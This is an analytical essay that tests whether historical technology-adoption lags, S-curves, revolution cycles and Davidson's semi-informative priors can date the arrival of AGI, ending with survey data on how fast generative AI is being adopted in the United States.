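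Even among the countries that passed the test, at least a tenth have an estimated arrival date for 4G before its 2009 launch. The 4G data measure how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so a lag of two years roughly reflects how soon companies started building networks.

The estimated arrival dates are also oddly close to the years when the data begin. Adding the average lag to the starting year gives an arrival date of 1999 for 2G, 2008 for 3G, 2011 for 4G and 2010 for electric vehicles. The data for these technologies begin in 2000, 2007, 2012 and 2010. Perhaps agencies began counting as soon as there was something to count, but the method may also be detecting the start of the records instead of the arrival of the technology.

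Fink and colleagues write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones, but their results don't support the second figure. The only post-2000 technologies in their dataset are 3G, with an average lag of 7 years, and 4G, with 2. The average for all technologies since 1950 is about 17 years, so "post-2000" may be a slip for "post-1950". A 15-year delay is about three times too long for a modern digital technology by the paper's own estimates.

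The 41-year average lag weights every country equally, regardless of size. Forecasts of AGI are usually about the first country to have it, or about widespread use in a rich country, so even an average of perfectly measured lags would be something few AI forecasters are trying to predict.

### From invention to widespread use in one market

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured how long 13 innovations took to go from the first laboratory test or working device to 20 percent of their eventual peak number in use. This is closer to what the forecasters want. Most of the innovations were studied in a single country that was an early market, such as wind power in Denmark and cash machines in Britain. The median time was 32 years. The flat-screen LCD television was the fastest, at 20 years, and the car was the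 slowest, at 69.

Business Standard (2017) reported different figures from this research, an average of 39 years for 14 innovations, citing a 2015 review by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC). According to UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies*, the working paper was a draft of the findings that later appeared in the journal. The published version has 13 innovations with a mean between 36 and 37 years, so much of the apparent drop from 39 to 32 years comes from using the median instead of the mean.

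Gross and colleagues split each delay at the point when the product went on sale, which is the most useful part of the study for AI. The median was 18 years before that point and 18 years after it, but the split varied a lot. Solar power took 37 years to reach the German grid commercially and 18 more to become widespread. Video recorders took 19 years to go on sale and 8 more to become widespread. The time before sale is the better guide to year A, when AGI first exists.

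Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, so the survivorship bias described earlier applies in full. They also included LED lights at 24 years, although LEDs made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the threshold. The 69 years for cars surprised the researchers. The United States had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and it first had a fifth of that number in 1954. Much of the growth after that came from a larger and richer population. If Americans buy still more cars, the date at which cars count as having become widespread will move later.

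Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, stopped counting much earlier, at the end of the formative phase, the period in which a new technology gets established before the mass market takes off. They counted from the first product that led to a continuing series of sales until 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology. Across 16 technologies, the phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for an oil-refining process to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without the steam engines, the average is about 18 years.

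Bento and Wilson then repeated the measurement with the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology, and the average rose from 22 years to 75. The technologies were the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of start and end dates.

### Why the numbers differ

The three studies have three technologies in common, and their results for them are far apart:

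| Technology | Fink and colleagues: arrival in the average country | Gross and colleagues: invention to 20% of peak | Bento and Wilson: first continuing sales to 2.5% of users | Bento and Wilson: widest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39 | 69 | 23 | 82 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 29 | 14 | 55 |
| Wind power | 23 | 40 | 15 | 115 |

Most of the disagreement about how long wind power took to spread is about when to start counting. The widest count starts in the 1890s, when people were already generating electricity from wind. Gross and colleagues chose 1957, and Fink and colleagues chose 1978, when a large turbine opened at Tvind in Denmark. All three dates are defensible. A start date for AI is also hard to choose, with candidates that include the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and the image-labeling result of 2012.

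The end threshold can matter just as much. Economists have fitted S-curves to adoption since Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, and the usual formula is:

share of users = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the year when adoption reaches half of it, and r sets the speed. On this curve, going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.39/r years. If that is 30 years, then r is about 0.146. Measuring adoption time up to 2.5 percent of the ceiling then gives a figure about 16 years shorter than measuring up to 20 percent, and 25 years shorter than measuring up to half. None of these thresholds is wrong, but the resulting adoption times for the same technology differ by more than many people's AGI forecasts do.

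Ray Kurzweil's chart of "mass use" sets the threshold at a quarter of the US population. *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) reproduces a version that The Economist made from Kurzweil's data. By Kurzweil's account, the telephone took half a century to reach this threshold and the Web took only a few years. The telephone took even longer to reach a higher threshold, since 80 percent of American households had a landline only in the 1960s, more than eighty years after its invention (World Economic Forum, 2018). *The long road to clean energy innovation* (Axios, 2020) reports forecasts by the International Energy Agency that use a much lower threshold, a 1 percent market share in the first country to adopt. The agency expected various clean technologies to take between 18 and more than 100 years from the first prototype to reach that share.

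A count of users misses how intensively they use a technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) studied data on about 115 technologies and found that growth does not follow the standard S-curve when intensity of use is included. This makes sense because the share of homes with electricity cannot pass 100 percent, but each home can keep adding appliances.

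Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. A technology's early arrival in a country is therefore weak evidence that it had a large effect there.

The economic historian Paul David studied how long new technologies take to raise productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled at the time that computers had raised measured productivity so little. David pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900, two decades before it brought large productivity gains to American factories. Owners of older factories had steam or water power that still worked, so replacing it early was often not worth the money. American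 productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, as David's comparison suggested it might, though it slowed again about ten years later. Electricity's delayed effect is a good reason not to expect an immediate economic boom from a new technology, but the evidence comes from one technology in one country.

### Whether adoption is speeding up

Kurzweil's chart is popular because it seems to show that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Data on adoption lags show the same pattern. Comin and Hobijn found that when a technology was invented ten years later, the lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and postwar globalization can't have started it. Fink and colleagues found that lags shrink by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, and it is tempting to extrapolate this trend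 to AI.

Other evidence is less clear. Bento and Wilson found no obvious trend toward shorter formative phases, and the earlier studies of consumer products that they cite disagree with one another. Gross and colleagues saw faster progress in more recent products but warned that their method exaggerates it. A product that is still growing has not reached its final peak, so measuring against its highest level so far makes it appear to reach 20 percent of its peak sooner than it really does.

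Data that stop in the present create a similar bias in the lags. The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the launch, so no country in the dataset could have a lag longer than that. A country that gets 4G in 2030 will raise the average only after the data are updated. Slow countries have had more than a century to appear in the electricity data. This bias can't explain the whole decline in lags, because personal computers have been around for fifty years and their lags are still short.

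These findings are compatible if they describe two different processes. Technologies now spread between countries much faster than they used to, probably because information, goods and companies also move faster. But a new kind of product still seems to take about as long as it ever did to get from its first sales to a solid foothold in its first market. The decline in adoption lags is therefore a good reason to expect AGI to reach Kenya or Peru soon after it reaches California, but a much weaker reason to expect it to reach California soon.

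### What makes a technology spread fast

The best predictor of how fast a technology spreads is whether the infrastructure it needs is already in place. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) contrasts electric vehicles, which need charging stations, with language models, which run over the existing internet and had users in nearly every country within days of ChatGPT's release. The telephone spread slowly partly because companies had to run a wire to each home, and the last homes were the hardest to reach.

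Bento and Wilson tested this idea on their 16 technologies. They sorted the technologies by how easily each could replace what people already used, and found that ready substitutes had shorter formative phases. Jet aircraft, which could use existing airports, took 7 years, and wind turbines, which could feed an existing electricity grid, took 15. Steam engines and cars took longer because they needed new infrastructure, skills and institutions. The size and initial cost of a technology didn't seem to explain the differences. But Bento and Wilson assigned the categories by their own judgment, and some technologies don't fit the pattern. They counted coal power among the technologies that needed new systems, but its formative phase was only 9 years.

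Gross and colleagues found the same tendency in their smaller sample. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 years for products that created a new market. Ways of generating electricity took 43 years, possibly because power stations last for decades and owners don't want to scrap them early.

Regulation can outweigh all of this. British companies built no large combined-cycle gas power stations for years, partly because a European rule restricted burning gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. The technology then became widespread in Britain within five years. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 percent of the cotton-growing land in the United States but five in South Africa. WIPO attributes the difference partly to South Africa's simpler approval process. A delay listed in a table can therefore mostly reflect how long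 a legal restriction lasted, which doesn't help predict how quickly a technology will spread under different laws.

The fastest cases look slower when the time spent building their infrastructure is included. The Web spread in a few years because it ran on the internet, which had been growing since 1969. Timothy Lee calculated that, counted from 1969, mass use took about thirty years. A forecaster who treats AI as a new service on an old network will predict a delay of a few years, while one who treats it as a new network will predict several decades. AI may well be both, since a chatbot needs only a browser, but robots that do physical work need factories to build them.

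### Delays inside AI

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the dates of six celebrated AI results with the dates of the algorithm and the data behind each one.

| Result | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
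| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Near-human labeling of objects in images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Human-level play on 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The advances came an average of about 18 years after the algorithm and less than 3 years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that data might be the bottleneck, and that the algorithms for much more impressive systems might already exist in old papers.

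These delays are more relevant to AGI's arrival than the adoption lag of the car, because they cover the time from an idea to a working system. But the difference between 18 and 3 years doesn't show that data was the bottleneck. Researchers often build a dataset because they think a problem is nearly ready to solve, in which case we should expect a short wait. Computers also became much faster between each algorithm and its famous result, so hardware could explain the long waits equally well. The comparison also has survivorship bias, because it leaves out algorithms and datasets that led to nothing.

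Wissner-Gross also wrote in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized human exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models were passing many such exams by 2023, but they used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the field did need a new algorithm. The result came about six years after that algorithm, a shorter wait than any in the table. Adding the 18-year average to the transformer's publication date would have given 2035.

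### Whether technologies come in regular cycles

Some people look for a recurring pattern across history instead of studying individual technologies. The best-known example is the economist Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which describes five great surges since the Industrial Revolution. In each one, investors put large sums into a new technology, usually ending in a bubble and a crash, and the technology then spreads through the rest of the economy over a longer period. Gross and colleagues summarize these revolutions as taking 43 to 66 years to mature.

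Perez dates the start of each surge by a symbolic event: Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. The gaps between them are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, an average of 50. Adding 50 to 1971 gives 2021, a year before ChatGPT, which can make the pattern seem convincing.

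Four gaps are too few for a precise estimate, however. Their standard deviation is about 13 years. If the gaps are independent draws from a bell curve, which is a generous assumption, the usual formula for predicting the next gap gives a 95 percent range of 50 years plus or minus 48. The next surge should then start between 1973 and 2069, a range wide enough to fit nearly any AI forecast.

Perez also chose the events with hindsight. Starting the computer age with the transistor in 1947 instead of the microprocessor would shorten the last gap from 63 years to 39 and move the predicted date. The surges may still describe well how investment bubbles and new technologies interact, and a reader could learn from them what tends to happen after a crash, but the gaps between them are not a sound basis for predicting when the next one will start.

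The *hype cycle* of the consulting firm Gartner is even less useful for predicting dates. It is a curve on which expectations for a new technology rise sharply to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The vertical axis shows expectations, which have no agreed unit, and the horizontal axis covers no fixed number of years. Gartner's analysts judge separately how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, so a forecaster who uses the cycle to predict when AGI will arrive is relying only on the analysts' opinion.

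AI has had its own booms and slumps, and people sometimes predict the next slump from the earlier ones. The two major "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply, began around 1974 and 1987. That is a single gap of 13 years, so there is no way to measure how much such gaps vary. Anyone who projected it forward would have expected new winters around 2000 and 2013, but in 2013 investment in AI was about to grow rapidly.

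## Turning past delays into a date for AGI

Forecasters need a rule for turning measured delays into a year for AGI. They can add a typical delay to a start date, extend the trend toward shorter delays, fit an S-curve, or treat the years without AGI as evidence of how hard it is to build.

### Adding a typical delay to a start date

The simplest rule, taken from the original argument, adds a lag L to a starting date T. AI has at least four plausible values of T: the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded the field, AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022. Based on estimates by Fink and colleagues, L could be 6 years (the internet), 14 years (personal computers) or 41 years (the average of all their estimates).

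| Start | Plus 6 years | Plus 14 years | Plus 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 1962 | 1970 | 1997 |
| 2012, AlexNet | 2018 | 2026 | 2053 |
| 2017, transformer | 2023 | 2031 | 2058 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 2028 | 2036 | 2063 |

The twelve dates run from 1962 to 2063, and five of them had passed without AGI by the end of 2025. Moving the start from 1956 to 2022 makes the date 66 years later, while lengthening the delay from 6 years to 41 makes it 35 years later. The three recent starts are at most ten years apart, so most of the disagreement among their dates comes from the delay.

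The rule assumes that the event in year T was to AGI what the first personal computer was to later personal computers, and that AI's lag will be typical, although the lags vary enormously. Even if both hold, T + L is only the year when whatever appeared in year T reaches the average country, because the lags measure how long an existing technology took to arrive in a country. For ChatGPT that year was 2022, since it had users almost everywhere within days.

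Forecasters can improve on the rule by using the whole list of delays and discarding those shorter than the time that has already passed. The median of the 31 technologies' average lags is 38 years, which puts AGI in 1994 if the count starts in 1956. But 70 years have passed, so only the four technologies with average lags of more than 70 years (spindles, ships, rail freight and rail passenger travel) can still serve as a guide. Their median lag is 97.5 years, which gives about 2053. The same correction gives about 2060 if the count starts in 2012 or 2022, and 2058 if it starts in 2017.

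With the correction, the four starting dates give forecasts within seven years of one another, instead of 66. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 2053 forecast relies on four technologies from 1825 or earlier, when nearly everything spread slowly, and the other three forecasts come from largely the same list. The correction is still sound, because a count that starts from an old date has to allow for the years in which nothing happened.

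### Extrapolating the shrinking of delays

Newer technologies tend to have shorter lags, so a forecaster might use the lag that the trend predicts for a technology as new as AI. Fink and colleagues fitted this equation to their worldwide data:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

Under this equation, an invention made 62 years after another has half the expected lag. For an invention of 2022, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108, so the expected lag is e^2.108, or about 8.2 years, which gives 2030. The 2017 start gives late 2025, the 2012 start gives 2021, and the 1956 start gives 1973.

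The equation fits some technologies much better than others. It predicts a lag of 14 years for anything invented in 1973, which is right for personal computers and mobile phones but 23 years too short for electric vehicles. It predicts less than 18 years for solar power, which took 56, and more than 9 for 4G, which took 2. The year of invention explains about 47 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the lag, so a forecast for a single new technology could easily be wrong by a factor of three, even if the trend continues.

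Fink and colleagues also fitted separate equations for rich and poor countries and for technologies invented after 1990. They give very different lags for an invention of 2022:

| Countries | All technologies | Technologies invented after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 8.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Advanced economies | 10.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Developing economies | 8.0 years | 1.7 years |

In the middle column, new technologies reach poor countries sooner than rich ones, but in the same researchers' data, advanced economies consistently adopted first. The order reverses because lags have fallen faster in developing economies, where they were much longer to begin with. The two trend lines cross for inventions of about 1980 and give the wrong order after that, which is a strong sign that the trend doesn't extend to 2022.

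The right-hand column shows the countries in the expected order again, but it is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one product. Companies could build each new network partly on the sites and customers of the last. The equation for advanced economies uses just 12 estimates, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it. A lag of 1.6 years is a reasonable guess for 5G, but there is less reason to expect it for AGI, which isn't a successor to these networks.

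All six numbers are still adoption lags. If the first AGI starts running in 2035, the worldwide equation predicts that it will reach the average country about seven years later, in 2042, but the equation gives no evidence about whether 2035 is right.

### Extrapolating from two revolutions

*The next technological revolution could come this century* (AidanGoth, 2023) applies a more ambitious version of the same idea to the gaps between whole technological revolutions. *Homo sapiens* originated about 300,000 years ago; the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, began about 10,000 years ago; and the Industrial Revolution began about 200 years ago. The first gap was therefore around 290,000 years and the second around 10,000, or about 30 times shorter. If the next gap is shorter by the same factor, another revolution would come about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution.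 A more exact version of the calculation put it about 70 years away.

The reasoning behind the constant factor is that each revolution might take roughly the same number of human-years of effort, which a growing population completes in less time. AidanGoth simulated a population that grew faster the larger it was, and the waits between revolutions did shrink by a constant factor.

But the gap between the two revolutions ranges from 5,800 to 11,800 years in the note, depending on whether the count starts at the end or the beginning of the Neolithic one. The same arithmetic puts the next revolution anywhere from about 80 years ago to about 280 years from now. Two waits also give only one ratio, so nobody can check whether the factor is constant. AidanGoth warned that the result probably isn't useful for forecasting. It was meant to test the claim that a revolution this century would be wildly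 out of line with history, and it does that fairly well, but it doesn't imply that the next revolution would be AGI.

### Fitting an S-curve

Forecasters who expect growth to level off can fit the S-curve formula given earlier, K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), with ceiling K, midpoint m and speed r. This means assuming that growth has a fixed ceiling and that the rise and the leveling off are mirror images. To get a date, they have to estimate all three numbers from the growth so far.

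The ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). The data then determine r and the product K × e^(−rm), but not K or m separately. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives practically the same curve. Here are two curves with r = 0.2, one with a ceiling ten times as high as the other:

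| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint 2040 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint 2051.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2020 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 12 | 13 |
| 2040 | 50 | 91 |
| 2060 | 98 | 845 |

Someone with slightly noisy data could not tell these curves apart in 2020, and might still have trouble in 2030.

World population shows how bad this can get. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, fitted an S-curve to 20th-century data and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, fitted another to population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, to be reached by the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on the second figure at up to 75 percent in either direction, but even the low end, around 440 billion, is nearly fifty times the first ceiling.

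More complete data don't guarantee a good estimate of the ceiling either. National internet adoption has been close to an ideal case for the formula, because nearly all countries followed roughly the same S-curve and differed mainly in timing, as Asymco's *On the future of the Internet and everything* (2014) found. Yet Modis declared the boom over in *The end of the internet rush* (2005), with use at 68 percent of people in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent elsewhere. In 2012 he wrote that the United States had already reached the 72 percent ceiling mentioned earlier, and that the world outside the US and the European Union would level off at 33 percent in about ten years.

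American use was already at 81 percent that year, according to figures Asymco cites. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) reports that about 6 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 72 percent, were online by July 2026. Even if every American and EU resident was online, about 69 percent of everyone else must have been too, more than twice Modis's ceiling. He did expect a second wave of growth in poorer countries once they had the infrastructure, but only after about a decade of slow growth. He was right about the shape of the curve, but his forecast depended on the ceiling, which he got wrong.

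### The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether technology as a whole has a ceiling within reach. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil expects AI to match any human by 2029 and expects the Singularity, when human and machine intelligence merge, in 2045. He accepts that individual technologies level off. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he described progress as a "cascade" of S-curves, one for each technological paradigm. Fisher and Severini explain that in his view each curve is steeper than the last, so overall growth stays exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil attributes this to positive feedback, in which people use the more capable methods from one stage to create the next.

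Modis replies that a cascade of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil grants that his trends will level off eventually, but only long after the Singularity. They agree on the general shape of growth but not on how far away the ceiling is, which no one can tell from early data.

To estimate how much growth remains, Modis used Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", the point where an exponential curve starts to look explosive. In his 2012 chapter, he put the knee at between 7 and 13 percent of the eventual ceiling for American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population. If AI or computing is at its knee now, it can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

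This argument undermines itself because it relies on finding the knee of an exponential curve. As Modis points out, such a curve has no knee, and the apparent one moves when the graph's scale changes. An estimate of the ceiling based on a knee chosen by eye is therefore also subjective. In his 2006 article, Modis offered two knees for world population, at 8 percent and 28 percent of the ceiling, depending on when people think the population explosion began.

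His other argument uses the milestones on which Kurzweil based a central chart. Modis collected 302 turning points from lists by various scientists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more change it brought. He then fitted two curves to the amounts of change, and each implies dates for the milestones after the internet:

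| Milestone | If change grows exponentially | If change follows an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential curve predicts milestones arriving every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change less than a year later. That didn't happen, so the exponential fit to these data has failed. This failure doesn't directly test Kurzweil's 2045 date, which according to Modis depends heavily on trends in computing power. Modis thought the uncertainty in the exponential date could easily be more than twenty years.

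The S-curve fitted the past only slightly better, which Modis called a weak argument for it. The data are also poor. One list in the collection came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He complained that Kurzweil then added a list that was the average of 13 others and counted it as another independent source. Modis also considered that there may be no acceleration at all, and that change might only seem to speed up because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, both columns of the table reflect human memory and can't be used to date AGI.

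A later analysis, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts AI as a milestone and still finds that the rate of change is at its peak now. But its method measures each milestone by the time until the next one, and the one after AI hasn't come yet. AI therefore contributes nothing to the fitted curve, and the result can't show whether AI has sped up change.

### An S-curve for AI itself

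A forecaster who wants an S-curve for AGI needs a measure of progress to plot. One candidate is the ten-domain score mentioned earlier, on which GPT-4 (March 2023) got 27 percent and GPT-5 (August 2025) got 57 percent. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the S-curve through those two points has a growth rate r of about 0.53 per year and reaches 90 percent in early 2029 and 99 percent in late 2033.

Those dates are less certain than they look. Once the ceiling is set, the curve has two free parameters, so it can pass exactly through any two rising points, and two scores can't test the fit. A curve with a ceiling of 70 percent fits the same scores equally well, and on that curve AI never reaches 90 percent. Choosing 100 percent assumes that present methods can reach AGI, which is most of what the forecast was meant to find out. The forecast also uses nothing from adoption history except the shape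 of the curve.

### Using years of failure as evidence

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956. If they haven't yet succeeded, the length of the attempt is evidence of how hard the problem is. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned this into a forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

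The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. If every possible daily probability of sunrise seems equally likely at first, the chance is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, after n years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

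Davidson found two serious problems with applying the rule to AGI. The rule gives researchers a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Few ambitious research projects have odds that good. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99 percent, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83 percent.

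The solution was to replace the 2 with a number k, chosen from what people know about other hard projects. The chance in the first year is then 1/k, and after n years of failure it is 1/(n + k). The chance of *not* getting AGI in the next year is (n + k − 1)/(n + k). For the year after, if AGI still hasn't arrived, it is (n + k)/(n + k + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

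chance of AGI within m more years = 1 − (n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1)

From 1956 to 2026, n is 70. The results for three values of k are:

| k | Next year | Within 10 years | By 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 51% | 2097 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 30% | 2195 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 17% | 2395 |

The last column follows from the formula, which gives a 50 percent chance of success after another n + k − 1 years. The forecaster therefore always expects to wait at least about as long as people have already waited.

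Seventy years of failure are weak evidence when k is large. At k = 300, they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to take hundreds of years isn't surprised that it hasn't arrived after seventy. Davidson concluded that anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon can't be basing that view mainly on the failure so far, and must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

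A large k also makes the start date matter less. At k = 2, the chance of AGI within ten years is 40 percent if the count begins in 2012 and 12.3 percent if it begins in 1956. At k = 300, the chances are 3.1 and 2.6 percent. People have arguably been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, and Davidson tested that start date too, giving ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly. The whole period before 1956 then counts as about 139 modern years, and at k = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 falls only from 4.2 to 3.1 percent.

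### How Davidson chose k

The value of k matters more than anything else in the calculation. Davidson drew it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that a serious scientific field has pursued | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | About 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
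| Powerful technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About 10 attempts, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved per year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

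The overall choice was 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. (The later summary by Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022), gives the first-year chance as 4 percent, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036.)

The first class shows how much judgment goes into the choice. A median of 75 years corresponds to a k of 76, which gives a 6.5 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years. Davidson raised k to 300 because the 11 examples were all successes and because AGI might be unusually hard. Both are good reasons, and the first is the survivorship bias discussed earlier. But the adjustment cuts the forecast by more than half, and no data determine how large it should be. Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from the figures by a factor of three or more.

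A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* went further, arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. This objection is fair if k describes what might have happened in 1956, but k can also be read as a typical duration, because the formula gives even odds of success within the first k − 1 years. A forecaster can then set k by asking the hard but meaningful question of how long a project like this usually takes.

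The formula also unrealistically makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later one. To check whether this mattered, Davidson supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely, and kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 percent with two achievements, and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. The unrealistic first year therefore makes the forecast slightly too low, but this matters much less than the choice of k.

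### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

Thousands of AI researchers probably make more progress toward AGI in a year than a few dozen do, so Davidson repeated the calculation with two other units of effort. In one version, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. In the other, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

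The version with researchers is easy to approximate. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson took this as the normal rate for a research field. The estimate for AI was 11 percent, based on the growth in published papers. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a normal year, so the 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 and the next ten as about 25. With k at 300, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 2.6 to 5.0 percent. The extra past failures lower the chance, but at this value of k the extra future trials raise it by more.

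Accounting for computing power raises the forecast further, because its price was falling fast and spending on it was rising fast. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. The largest training run by 2020 had cost about $4.6 million. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 was 11 percent if spending on the largest run rose to $100 million by then, and 20 percent if it rose to $100 billion.

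| What counts as an attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| 1 percent more researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1 percent more computing power | 15% | 2–25% |

The computing estimate relies partly on comparisons with biology. One supposes that AGI has even odds of arriving once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which Davidson put at about 10^24 operations. Another uses all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. The two figures differ by a factor of 10^17, and Davidson didn't literally believe either comparison. They are useful mainly for showing that the forecast holds up under very different assumptions.

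Davidson gave the three versions equal weight, set aside a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and then lowered the weight of any version that made the failure to build AGI by 2020 look surprising. The final estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Epoch AI reports the same forecast as about an 11 percent chance by 2050, reaching 50 percent only after 2100.

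These low estimates come from a method that deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021 and thought it made the chances for the next few years too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the formula treats the last five years like any other five years without AGI, although in that time AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures.

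## Checking the comparison against how AI itself is spreading

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, statistical agencies and companies have measured how quickly people take up *generative AI*, the tools that produce text, images or code on request. Their data provide a test of the original argument's third premise, that AI will take about as long to spread as earlier technologies did.

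### AI beside the PC and the internet at the same age

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Their online Real-Time Population Survey uses a nationally representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 62 percent of these adults used generative AI by May 2026, up from 45 percent in the first survey. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 percent. The US government's Current Population Survey has older figures for computers and the internet:

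| Technology | Count starts | Age when surveyed | Use in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 3.2 years (October 1984) | About 25% of workers used a computer at work |
| Internet | Opened fully to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 3.6 years (December 1998) | About 33% of people |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3.5 years (May 2026) | 45% of workers, 62% of adults under 65 |

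On these dates, generative AI is ahead of both. Bick, Blandin and Deming had concluded from their 2024 data that it was spreading faster overall than PCs or the internet had, but only about as fast at work as PCs had.

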